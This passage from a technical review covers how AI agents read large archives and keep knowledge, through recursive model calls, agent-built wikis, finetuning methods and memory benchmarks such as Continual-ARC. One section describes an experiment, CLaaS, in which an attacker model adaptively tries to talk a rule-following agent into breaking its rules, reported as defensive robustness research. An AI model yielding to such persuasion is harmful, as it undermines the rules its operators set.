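Reading the Stainless archive would take 8,400 sub-agents at 50,000 tokens each, and their summaries would come to 12.6 million tokens. No lead agent could read that much, so another 252 agents would have to summarise the summaries. That would still leave 378,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window, so a third round would be needed. A detail would reach the lead agent only if it was included in the summaries from all three rounds. The reading would cost around $3,460 at Fable 5.2's price, nearly all of it for the first round. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's current platform runs at most 25 threads at once, so the first round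 alone would take 336 batches.

In practice a lead agent would send its sub-agents only to promising parts of the archive, so the method is a form of parallel search. It works best when the parts of a question are independent. If one sub-agent reads a bakery's January invoices, another reads June's, and a dairy billed the same delivery in both months, each invoice looks normal by itself and neither summary mentions it. The lead agent then reports that it found no duplicates. To catch this failure, a tester can take a few facts that matter only in combination and plant them in different sub-agents' shares of the archive.

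There is little independent evidence on divided reading. Zhang and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which GPT-5 had the whole OOLONG list in its context and could also pass subtasks to other model calls. It scored 40%, compared with 44% without these helpers, and the average cost rose about sixfold, from $0.14 to $0.85. The result shows that adding helpers can raise costs without improving accuracy, but it does not test Anthropic's design, which keeps most of the text out of the lead agent's context.

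### Letting a model call itself

Zhang and colleagues designed the Recursive Language Model (RLM) to get past these limits. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model works on it by writing code, in the following steps.

1. The harness tells the model how long the text is, shows it the first few words, and explains how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes a short program. The program can print an extract, search for a word, cut the text into pieces, or send any piece to another copy of the model with a question.
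3. The harness runs the program and keeps the results as variables. It shows the model only the beginning of anything the program prints.
4. The model writes another program, and so on, until it stores its answer in a variable that marks the end.

To add up the bakery's spending by type of flour, the model could write a loop that sends each of the 5,000 invoices to a new copy of the model, asks what kind of flour the invoice lists, and stores the reply. Each copy would read its invoice in a short, fresh context, and ordinary code would then add up the amounts exactly. A lead agent that assigns work in prose would have to write out 5,000 separate instructions.

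The main model's context window still sets a loose limit on how many steps it can take. If the window holds K tokens and each step adds at most c, the model can take about K/c steps. With a window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per step, it can run about 136 programs, one per step, and each program can start thousands of calls.

The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets where Zhang and colleagues report one. In the RLM runs, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. OpenCode is an open-source programming agent.

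| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Keyword search and code | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
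| RLM, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For questions that depend on a few documents, most of the benefit of a recursive language model (RLM) comes from keeping the text outside the context and letting the model explore it with code, rather than from recursion. An RLM that could not call itself scored 88% on BrowseComp-Plus, and OpenCode with the documents in a file scored 94%, higher than any of the RLMs.

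Sub-calls matter more when the model has to read everything, as in OOLONG, where they raised the score from 36% to 56%. On OOLONG-Pairs, code without sub-calls raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9, perhaps partly because a program can assemble a long list of pairs that the model would otherwise have to write out one by one.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. OOLONG has 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points, and OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries. The compaction runs used GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write the summaries, which probably lowered their scores. The pattern also does not hold for every model. With Qwen3-Coder, adding sub-calls raised the OOLONG score from 43.5% to 48% but lowered the CodeQA score from 66% to 56%.

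An RLM's costs vary widely from one question to the next. With two levels of sub-calls, an OOLONG question cost GPT-5 $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few questions must have cost many times the average. *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports worse problems with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. With deeper recursion, they made redundant calls, broke the required output format, and used far more time and tokens. But GPT-5 did best on OOLONG-Pairs at the deepest level, so the right depth seems to depend on the model as well as the task. Capping the number of calls and logging each one is a sensible precaution that makes a runaway loop easy to spot.

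A wrong answer from a sub-call is harder to notice, since the program adds it to the total like any other. Checking a random sample of the stored replies against the text gives an estimate of how often sub-calls return wrong answers.

Models can get better at reading in this way. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working as an RLM on unrelated tasks. Its scores on their tests rose by a median of 28.3%. The training taught it how to handle long texts rather than what any particular text contained. (Training a model on the corpus itself is the subject of the next section.)

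An RLM keeps nothing after it answers. If the owner asks tomorrow about butter instead of flour, the RLM has to go through all 5,000 invoices again.

### Building a wiki between sessions

Agents can avoid some of this repetition by organising the material before anyone asks a question. Researchers at UC Berkeley and the company Letta proposed a version of this called sleep-time compute, in which a model uses idle time to reorganise the context it already has. In offline consolidation, which applies the same process to an agent's external memory, the agent rereads old logs or documents between sessions, then corrects and rearranges what it has stored. Anthropic calls this "dreaming", but 박정환 (2026) cautions in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean commentary on the research, that the experiments do not show agents remembering the way human brains do.

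On Anthropic's platform, a developer picks an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions as input. According to The Decoder, the process removes duplicates and outdated entries and writes a new store, leaving the original intact. The developer pays for the tokens used. The developer can also add written instructions, and the example in Anthropic's documentation is to focus on coding style preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. The same process can correct mistakes in an agent's notes (covered in a later section).

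In the Stainless experiment, agents wrote a wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects, from company documents. 机器之心 gives the fullest account. Agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files over as many as 128 sessions. They wrote and corrected pages, merged pages that covered the same thing, and checked statements against the original documents. Each session continued from where earlier ones had stopped, and the agents coordinated their work through a shared log.

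Anthropic's researchers then asked Claude 25 questions about the archive and graded the answers against a list of criteria. Claude met 13% of the criteria using only a wiki from two sessions of work, and 48% using the wiki from 128 sessions.

The 13% is Claude's score with a very thin wiki and no search tool, not its score without a wiki. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* is therefore misleading when it presents the increase as a rise in the accuracy of Claude's answers thanks to the wiki. With the search tool and no wiki, Claude met 53% of the criteria. Even after 128 sessions of preparation, the wiki alone was slightly worse than an ordinary search.

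Claude scored highest when it had both the wiki and search, starting at 54% and reaching 61%, apparently as the wiki grew. Claude probably learned from the pages what existed and where to look, then used search to find details the pages had left out. The advantage over search alone was eight percentage points. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because eight points would equal the criteria for two of the 25 questions if every question had the same number of criteria.

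The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, because Claude did less searching. Over 25 questions, that is 500,000 tokens, or about 3,900 for each of the 128 sessions that built the wiki. The sessions almost certainly used far more. If each used a million tokens, the wiki would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as were used to build it, and the agents would still have had enough tokens to read less than a third of the archive. 박정환 also notes that building and maintaining a wiki takes separate computation. A company that asks hundreds of questions a day about its archive could save that many tokens within weeks, while one that asks a few a month would probably do better with search unless the better answers are worth the money.

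The missing comparison is between equal budgets. The agent with search alone did not have the benefit of 128 earlier sessions. It might have closed the gap if it had been free to spend the same number of tokens on longer searches or on checking its answers. (Whether a wiki would keep improving with still more sessions is a question for the later section on claims that go beyond the results.)

### Where a wiki helped and where it did not

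Anthropic also tried the method on legal documents from the Harvey LAB benchmark. In one test, Claude answered 24 questions about a merger. More than half required information from several files, and many called for judgement or arithmetic. According to 机器之心, Claude scored 87% when it consulted a wiki and 73% when it could only search. This is the best evidence that a wiki helps with combining information from several documents, though it comes from one set of files and few questions.

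The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task from the same benchmark, in which Claude had to write a legal brief. Each point the graders looked for was often in a single file that a search could find, so the wiki had little to connect. The contrast with the merger questions fits Zhang and colleagues' results, where a method's value depended on how much of the text a question drew on.

In a third case the wiki grew larger than its source. The agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes. At roughly four characters per token, the originals came to about 30,000 tokens, so they would all have fit in Claude's context window. The agents had copied and rearranged the material without condensing it. Comparing a wiki's size with that of its source is an easy way to catch this.

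In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time. They overwrote one another's entries, summarised some terms badly and left others out. Graders checked whether a brief based on the resulting wiki described the contract terms correctly. It covered 41 of the 57 facts they wanted, or 72%.

Anthropic's researchers then had Claude examine the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki, and build it again. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the score went up. Some of the improvement may be specific to that list of 57 facts, because the failures that guided the revision came from the same task. Testing the instructions on new contracts would show how much of the improvement carries over.

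Even so, the repair makes sense, because two agents cannot overwrite each other if they never write to the same page, and a quotation cannot lose the word "not" the way a summary can. Testers should also count the source documents that the wiki never cites and compare a sample of its statements with the originals. An error in a wiki can do more damage than a failed search, because it may affect every later answer that relies on the page.

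### Testing for an overall view

The merger questions come closest to testing an overall view, because many of them need judgement. But a list of criteria covers only what the testers already thought important. A person who understands a field can also notice that nobody has asked the important question, or that a document that should exist is missing.

OOLONG is designed so that the label for one entry does not depend on the other entries, which lets a program divide them among sub-agents. Documents in a real archive can depend on each other. For example, a memo from March may cancel a policy from January, or a definition in one contract may change what another requires. A sub-agent that sees only the January policy can summarise it accurately and still mislead the lead agent.

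Several kinds of test would go further. Researchers could withhold the last year of a company's documents, let agents study the rest, and ask what problems the company was about to face, using the withheld documents to help grade the answers. They could plant a false report that contradicts many true ones and see whether any agent points out the conflict, in the wiki or elsewhere. They could also write the questions after the wiki is finished, so that the agents couldn't organise its pages around them, and ask people who worked at the company the same questions.

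## Putting new knowledge into the model's weights

A wiki reduces how much an agent has to search, but the agent still has to find and read the right page for every question. Training the model on the archive would avoid that, but it can damage the model's existing knowledge. It can also produce a model that can reproduce an invoice's text but can't answer a question about it.

### What further training changes

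A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. During training, software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, measures the error, and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the error smaller. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Finetuning continues this process on new text with an already trained model.

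Suppose the bakery's software firm finetunes a model on the mill's invoices. The error depends only on those invoices, so the model can get worse at reading the dairy's without the error increasing. Both abilities rely on many of the same weights, so a step that helps with one can hurt the other. The original training mixed the examples together, so the weights had to suit all of them.

Training a model on new facts can severely damage what it already knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them, the score still fell by 71%.

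One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Lin and colleagues object that the set of old examples grows as the model learns more. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why replay or something like it is necessary. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that, as finetuning continues, the probability of old correct paths that conflict with the new task falls toward zero.

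### Memorising a text and being able to use it

A model that has memorised "The mill delivered 40 sacks of rye on 4 July" can finish the sentence from its first few words. It may still fail when asked who supplied the rye, because it was trained only to predict the end of the sentence from the beginning.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small component, attached to a frozen model, to predict a long financial document token by token. With this component, the model reproduced the text almost perfectly but did badly on questions that required reasoning about it.

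Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Self-Adapting Language Models* when they trained the model itself. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, could answer questions about short passages when they were in its context. Without the passages, it got 32.7% right. Finetuning it on a passage raised this only to 33.5%.

A test of whether a model has stored new knowledge in its weights should hide the source text from the model and ask questions worded differently from that text. Completing sentences from the training text would show only that the model had memorised them.

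### Models that write their own training material

Rewriting the text before training helps the model learn its content. The sentence about the rye might become "The bakery bought rye in July" and "The mill sells rye", so the model can learn the same fact from several sentences. Zweiger and colleagues had Qwen list the implications of each passage, then finetuned it on both the passage and the list.

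Their main method, SEAL, also trains the model to write better lists.

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate lists, which the researchers call self-edits.
2. The software finetunes a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best copy.

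The experiment had two rounds, each with 50 passages and five lists per passage. The table gives the share of questions the model then answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Training material | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
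| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With 200 passages, SEAL gained 11.1 percentage points, of which 8.3 came from Qwen's untrained rewriting. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote slightly less useful material than Qwen in that test. Even with SEAL, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, although the passages were simple enough for it to understand when it could read them.

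SEAL doesn't solve forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they did not collapse. The method is also slow. Testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 500 candidates in the two training rounds one at a time would take four to six hours. Each training passage also needs its own questions and answers, which a company's archive won't have. The researchers suggest the model could write these too.

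### Compressing a corpus by asking questions about it

As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, so that it can refer back to earlier text. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a 128,000-token text, according to Eyuboglu and colleagues.

Their alternative, a Cartridge, is a much smaller cache produced by training. The model's weights stay frozen, so the knowledge goes into a separate file of learned numbers that an operator can load or remove. The software makes a Cartridge as follows.

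1. It cuts the corpus into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. It puts one piece in the model's context with a general request, such as to ask a question or summarise something.
3. The model writes a question about the piece and answers it.
4. The software adjusts the Cartridge until the model, using the Cartridge alone, makes nearly the same predictions as it did with the piece in its context.

The last step is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the predictions of another (the teacher). Here both are the same model, but only the teacher is given the text.

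The researchers tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. On average, the Cartridges matched the quality of reading the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. In the hardest test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to translate Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook, although the model's context window holds only 128,000 tokens. With a Cartridge made from the whole book, it translated about as well as it did after reading a hand-picked 60,000-token selection.

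A Cartridge also did little harm to the model's unrelated abilities. As the researchers made it larger, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 54.3%. When they stored the same material with LoRA, the score fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they enlarged the added matrices.

Training a Cartridge for the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, expensive Nvidia processors. That takes far more computation than having the model read the text once, so the method is worthwhile only when many people ask about the same documents.

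In a related approach, *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) gives users some control over what goes into such a store through an instruction attached to each document. A clinic could use old phone calls to teach a system when nurses refer a patient to a doctor, while telling it to ignore the outdated doses mentioned in the calls. The instruction shapes what the system writes into a compact numerical memory, and the model's weights do not change in use.

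### Changing only a few parameters

If forgetting happens because new and old knowledge share weights, changing fewer weights should reduce it. Lin and colleagues replaced one of their model's 22 feedforward layers with a memory of a million slots. Each token normally uses all the weights in a feedforward layer, but it uses only a few of the memory's slots.

Some slots help with nearly everything, such as grammar, and changing them would cause damage. So the researchers score each slot by how specific it is to the new text:

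score = share of the new batch's lookups × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. They set N to 1,000. A slot that takes 1% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log(1) is zero. One that takes the same 1% but appears in only nine scores about 0.046. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone.

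When 500 slots could change at each step, the model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as with full finetuning, and its score on the general questions fell by 11% rather than 89%. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia paragraphs, it learned the new material as well as with the other methods and again forgot much less.

The original model was trained with a memory layer from the start, but most models are not. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained and also reports little forgetting, whereas full finetuning badly damaged the same models' arithmetic reasoning.

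### Using the model as its own teacher

Ordinary finetuning makes a model imitate text that someone else wrote, which may be unlike anything it would write itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train it on its own writing instead. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example. The student answers a question, and the training moves its predictions toward the ones that the teacher makes for the same words. In symbols, the training reduces

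average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, example)]

over answers that the student writes. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the example no longer makes any difference, which means that the student has absorbed it. (In practice, a version that swaps the roles of the two distributions worked better.)

The method depends on a good teacher that is not too different from the student. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% right alone and 100% when shown a correct response to the same question. Seeing that response makes the score less impressive, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 answers the researchers checked by hand. The teacher's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, a unit of divergence, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary finetuning, and a smaller change is less likely to damage the model.

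Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept all three with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary finetuning each skill declined once training on the next one began. They also taught a model about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. They report that self-distillation gave higher accuracy than ordinary finetuning on both the skills and the new facts.

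A sequence of three skills is short, and the method may still change a model more than necessary. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original version treats the teacher's predictions as the full target, which favours learning new things over retaining old ones. It proposes moving the model only part of the way towards those predictions.

### Training while reading

A model can also update its weights as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a 3-billion-parameter model that can look back over only the last 8,000 tokens. The model takes a training step after every 1,000 tokens on what it has just read, so it updates its weights 128 times over a 128,000-token text. It retains information from more than 8,000 tokens back only through these updates.

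Two features make this work. The original training includes this same procedure, so the model starts with weights that improve quickly when it reads something new. The updates change only the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those blocks has an extra layer that stays frozen to protect older knowledge.

At 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next token at least as well as one that could look back at the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But good average prediction does not guarantee that the model can recall a specific detail, such as a date, and Tandon and colleagues present the method as a way to keep what matters while losing detail. In their tests, the model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so nothing carries over from earlier texts. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first chooses which passages are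 worth training on.

The table sets these methods side by side. They used different tests, so the results do not rank them.

| Method | Parameters | New material | Result on new material | Effect on older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion | 200 passages | 43.8% correct, up from 32.7% | Gradual decline over repeated edits |
| Cartridges | 3 and 8 billion | 100,000–484,000 tokens | About equal to reading the text | MMLU 54.7% to 54.3% as the Cartridge grew |
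| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | At least equal to full finetuning | General questions down 11% |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion (tool use) | Three skills; 200,000 tokens | Better than ordinary finetuning | Earlier skills kept |
| Training while reading | 3 billion | Up to 128,000 tokens | Prediction at least equal to full attention | Frozen layers protect old knowledge |

These models are all small by current standards, and the amounts of text are small too. The largest corpus in the table is about a thousandth the size of the Stainless archive.

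### Learning from deployment

In these experiments, researchers chose the training material in advance, whereas a deployed agent would have to learn from whatever it encounters in its work. That constraint rules out some common training methods. GRPO, for example, has a model try the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average, but a customer's request normally comes only once.

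*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that learns from single attempts. It saves each conversation with a score from an automatic checker. A separate process repeatedly uses these records to update a LoRA component, then loads the new version into the running system. Reusing records matters because there is so little data, but training on records that were too old, and so came from outdated versions of the model, made the system unstable.

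The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups and tested the agent after each group. The table shows how often the agent obeyed the rules, averaged over nine runs.

| Method | Scenarios not yet seen (%) | All scenarios at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) |
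|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Past examples in context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

The methods in the last three rows change the model's weights. PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from the score alone, while SDPO also uses written feedback. The 61.2% figure is the most informative because it was measured on scenarios the agent had not yet trained on.

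Fallah and colleagues emphasise that SDPO's final score is three times that of learning in context. But learning in context was a weak baseline, because the agent with past examples in its context did worse than one that learned nothing. A well-kept set of notes might have done better. The forgetting figures cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they don't show whether the agent got worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. The researchers also cite earlier work that found more forgetting in larger models, so the result may not extend to a frontier system.

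Training can also teach a model to make better use of notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports the company's own tests of this, which used reinforcement learning and notes written by another agent. One of the three test archives was a fictional law firm's files, about 100 million tokens long. The models included Qwen 3.8 27B, which is larger than any in the academic experiments above. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with the untrained model using the same notes, and cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

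The models seem to have learned general habits, such as which notes to open and when to check the original file. Engram found that a model trained once still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. This suggests that it makes sense to keep facts that change in files and train the skill of using them into the weights. However, Engram ran and reported these tests itself. The training and test questions also came from the same archives, so the results don't show whether the habits would help at another company.

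### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how the world changes. It compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, leave the model's weights unchanged. ACE keeps a playbook, while GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The others include ordinary finetuning, self-distillation, GRPO, Cartridges and a form of training while reading.

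The first experiment covered three unrelated subjects in sequence: tool use, finance and biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all that gain when it moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

The next test used monthly copies of Wikipedia, in which some facts had changed and others had not. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than the other methods, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on them fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without such a loss.

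The third task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Any single report contains only weak evidence, so a method has to accumulate it over years. Self-distillation raised accuracy from near 50% to about 62% on years it had not trained on, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years.

In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of linked actions in an email program. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Finetuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40%. Both agents still failed most of the ten-step chains.

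The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these conditions. The experiments support this for GEPA and ACE on a small model, but not for external memory in general. None of the eight methods looks facts up, although lookup is the obvious alternative to retraining. When a Wikipedia fact changes, an agent could search the current page and leave every other fact untouched.

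The poor result for self-distillation comes from an adapted version of the method. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher the new information in its context. In the comparison, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which lacked the new facts and so pulled the student back toward the old ones.

The evidence favours keeping knowledge outside the weights when someone can write it down briefly, the agent can find it, and it may change. The mill's date format meets all three conditions. External notes can also be kept when the model is replaced. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that experience stored by one model remained useful to another, whereas new weights are tied to one model. Training makes more sense for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging which invoices look wrong after seeing thousands of them, or for material that so many people use that reading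 it each time costs more than training.

None of these experiments updated the weights of a frontier model while the public was using it. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems "remain static after deployment". A developer might train on user data continuously without publishing the details, but frequent model releases would not show that it does. Convincing documentation would compare the weights before and after a period of use, with the same harness and no saved notes, and include scores on older tasks after hundreds of updates.

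## What agents keep from a sequence of tasks

*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early demonstration that an agent can learn by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. Its agent worked in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment with tasks such as growing a plant, and updated its notes between attempts. Notes from earlier tasks raised its score on the first attempt at new tasks by 13 points, and further updates added another 7.

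Later benchmarks have been less encouraging. Many agents save plenty of notes and do no better for it, and their logs often show why.

### The memory loop

When the bookkeeper corrects a date the bakery's agent entered, the agent has to decide that the correction is worth keeping and write it in the suppliers' file. Later, the harness has to load that line and the agent has to apply it. If the mill changes its format, the agent also has to rewrite the line. If any step fails, the agent can end up no better off than if it had kept nothing.

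| Step | How it can fail | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent never produces a usable action | Sessions end after repeated requests for a valid reply |
| Receive feedback | The agent writes its note before it knows the result | Notes describe attempts but not outcomes |
| Decide what to write | The agent saves vague advice, or a guess as a fact | Notes would fit any task, or go beyond what the session showed |
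| Store | The note goes somewhere that disappears with the session | A successful save, then an empty store next time |
| Retrieve | The harness loads the wrong notes | The right note is in the store but not in the context |
| Apply | The agent ignores the note or makes a slip in using it | The note is in the context, and the old error comes back |
| Revise | A wrong or incomplete note stays as it was | The same text before and after feedback that contradicts it |

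The feedback problem can come from the test itself. The benchmark in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) initially closed each session before reporting to the harness whether the last answer was right. The harnesses' automatic reviews therefore saved attempts without their outcomes, until the researchers added a final turn that gave the result.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a clear example of a bad decision about what to write down. An agent playing a puzzle game saw a bar on the screen and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on. Later agents in the same project kept their rules as short programs, which an agent can run against the recorded moves. A mismatch shows that the rule needs changing.

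A correct note can also hold an agent back. In *Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 5 solved two series of 20 related systems of equations. With memory, the effort per system fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The agents found a partial shortcut within the first few systems and kept reusing it, but never adopted the full method. They stayed much slower than a solver that had the hidden structure from the start.

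Rewriting notes to help with a new task may break something that worked on earlier tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) found that automatic improvements to an agent accumulated only when the process included checks against such losses.

### Continual-ARC: puzzles that come back

Lenton and colleagues built the most detailed test of this loop from ARC, a family of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Their sequence of 200 puzzles uses 25 rules, each appearing eight times with a new grid every time. Because the grids change, saved answers are useless, but an agent that remembers a rule can immediately solve the next puzzle that uses it. Half the time, a rule returns within about five puzzles, and the longest gap is 141 puzzles.

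Every puzzle starts a new conversation and carries a label that identifies its rule. The agent can submit a grid and learn only whether it is correct, or ask for an example of the rule. Each wrong answer and each example uses one point of a 16-point budget, with a limit of eight of each, and an unsolved puzzle counts as using all 16. An agent that asks for two examples and makes one mistake before solving the puzzle uses 3/16 of its budget, or 19%.

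After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests. One has 100 new puzzles that follow the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 puzzles with rules that the agent has never met. A copy of the agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle takes the same tests. The score is

share saved = (wiped copy's spending − agent's spending) / wiped copy's spending

The best possible spending is zero, so this is normalised gain applied to costs.

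Two simple methods without an agent harness serve as references. An example cache stores every example the model has bought and shows it again for free when the rule returns. A program library prompts the model to write a Python program that reproduces the examples, saves the program automatically, and runs it whenever the rule returns.

The table gives the share saved by two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. In the rows that mention notes, instructions or training, the models ran in a harness called prime-agent.

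| Method | Qwen, familiar rules (%) | GLM, familiar rules (%) | Qwen, new rules (%) | GLM, new rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of the agent's own choosing | −1 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| Notes, with a request to save liberally | 2 | 26 | 0 | −3 |
| Instructions to keep one program per rule | 3 | 74 | −1 | 7 |
| Example cache | 37 | 44 | −1 | −2 |
| Program library | 65 | 81 | 3 | 5 |
| Training Qwen's weights | 57 | – | 29 | – |

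When the models chose their own notes, neither saved as much as the example cache, which stores examples without trying to learn from them. GLM's 12% comes from one run through the sequence. Two more runs gave 29% and 37%, and the three together gave 25%, so its notes helped somewhat. Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent and two other public harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. Without guidance, none of the three saved a measurable amount on either test.

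### Why the agents' own notes saved so little

The logs show a different failure in each case. GLM wrote 106 notes in prime-agent, including at least one for every rule. But the harness showed it at most six notes at the start of a puzzle, and chose them before the puzzle's label was known. Rules that already had a note came back 154 times, and the harness displayed the matching note only 40 times. The notes helped when GLM saw them. It used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 puzzles and 23.7% on the other 114, close to the 24.7% that a wiped copy used on returning rules.

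With GPT-6 Luna in the same harness, no notes were kept between sessions. prime-agent deletes a note when the session ends unless the agent sets an option to make it permanent. The instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never set the option in 600 sessions, so every puzzle began with an empty store.

Hermes-agent stored and retrieved its skills reliably, loading them on 524 of 525 returns, but they mostly contained general advice on how to approach a puzzle and didn't lower its costs. They may have displaced useful work. At the lowest of three effort settings, the agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory and 15.4 times without it. Some skills named a particular rule, and the agent solved only 52% of the puzzles that involved one of those rules, compared with 81% of the others. This doesn't prove that the skills did harm, since the agent may have written them about the rules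 it found hardest.

Openclaw's rule for keeping memories was too strict. Its scheduled review would promote a memory to the permanent file only after the agent had searched for it several times in different ways, and no memory ever met that condition.

Lenton and colleagues disclose that two of the harnesses were not fully working. Some of prime-agent's add-ons failed to load, including one for reviewing its notes. In repeat runs with the add-ons installed, GLM used 13.0% of its budget rather than 15.4% in one comparison and 15.8% rather than 17.5% in another, but both differences could be chance. Openclaw's memory search relied on an outside service that the test environment blocked. Switching search on made no clear difference in a short trial. Even so, the harness results are better evidence about how memory systems fail than about which harness is best.

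### One program for each rule

A plain request to record anything useful helped in some cases. With this request, GPT-6 Luna's saving on familiar rules reached 42% in prime-agent, but its savings of 18% in hermes-agent and 7% in openclaw could have been due to chance. Openclaw wrote 190 notes across its three runs after the request. The surviving logs cover 329 returns to a familiar rule, and the agent opened a note named for the rule in only one of them.

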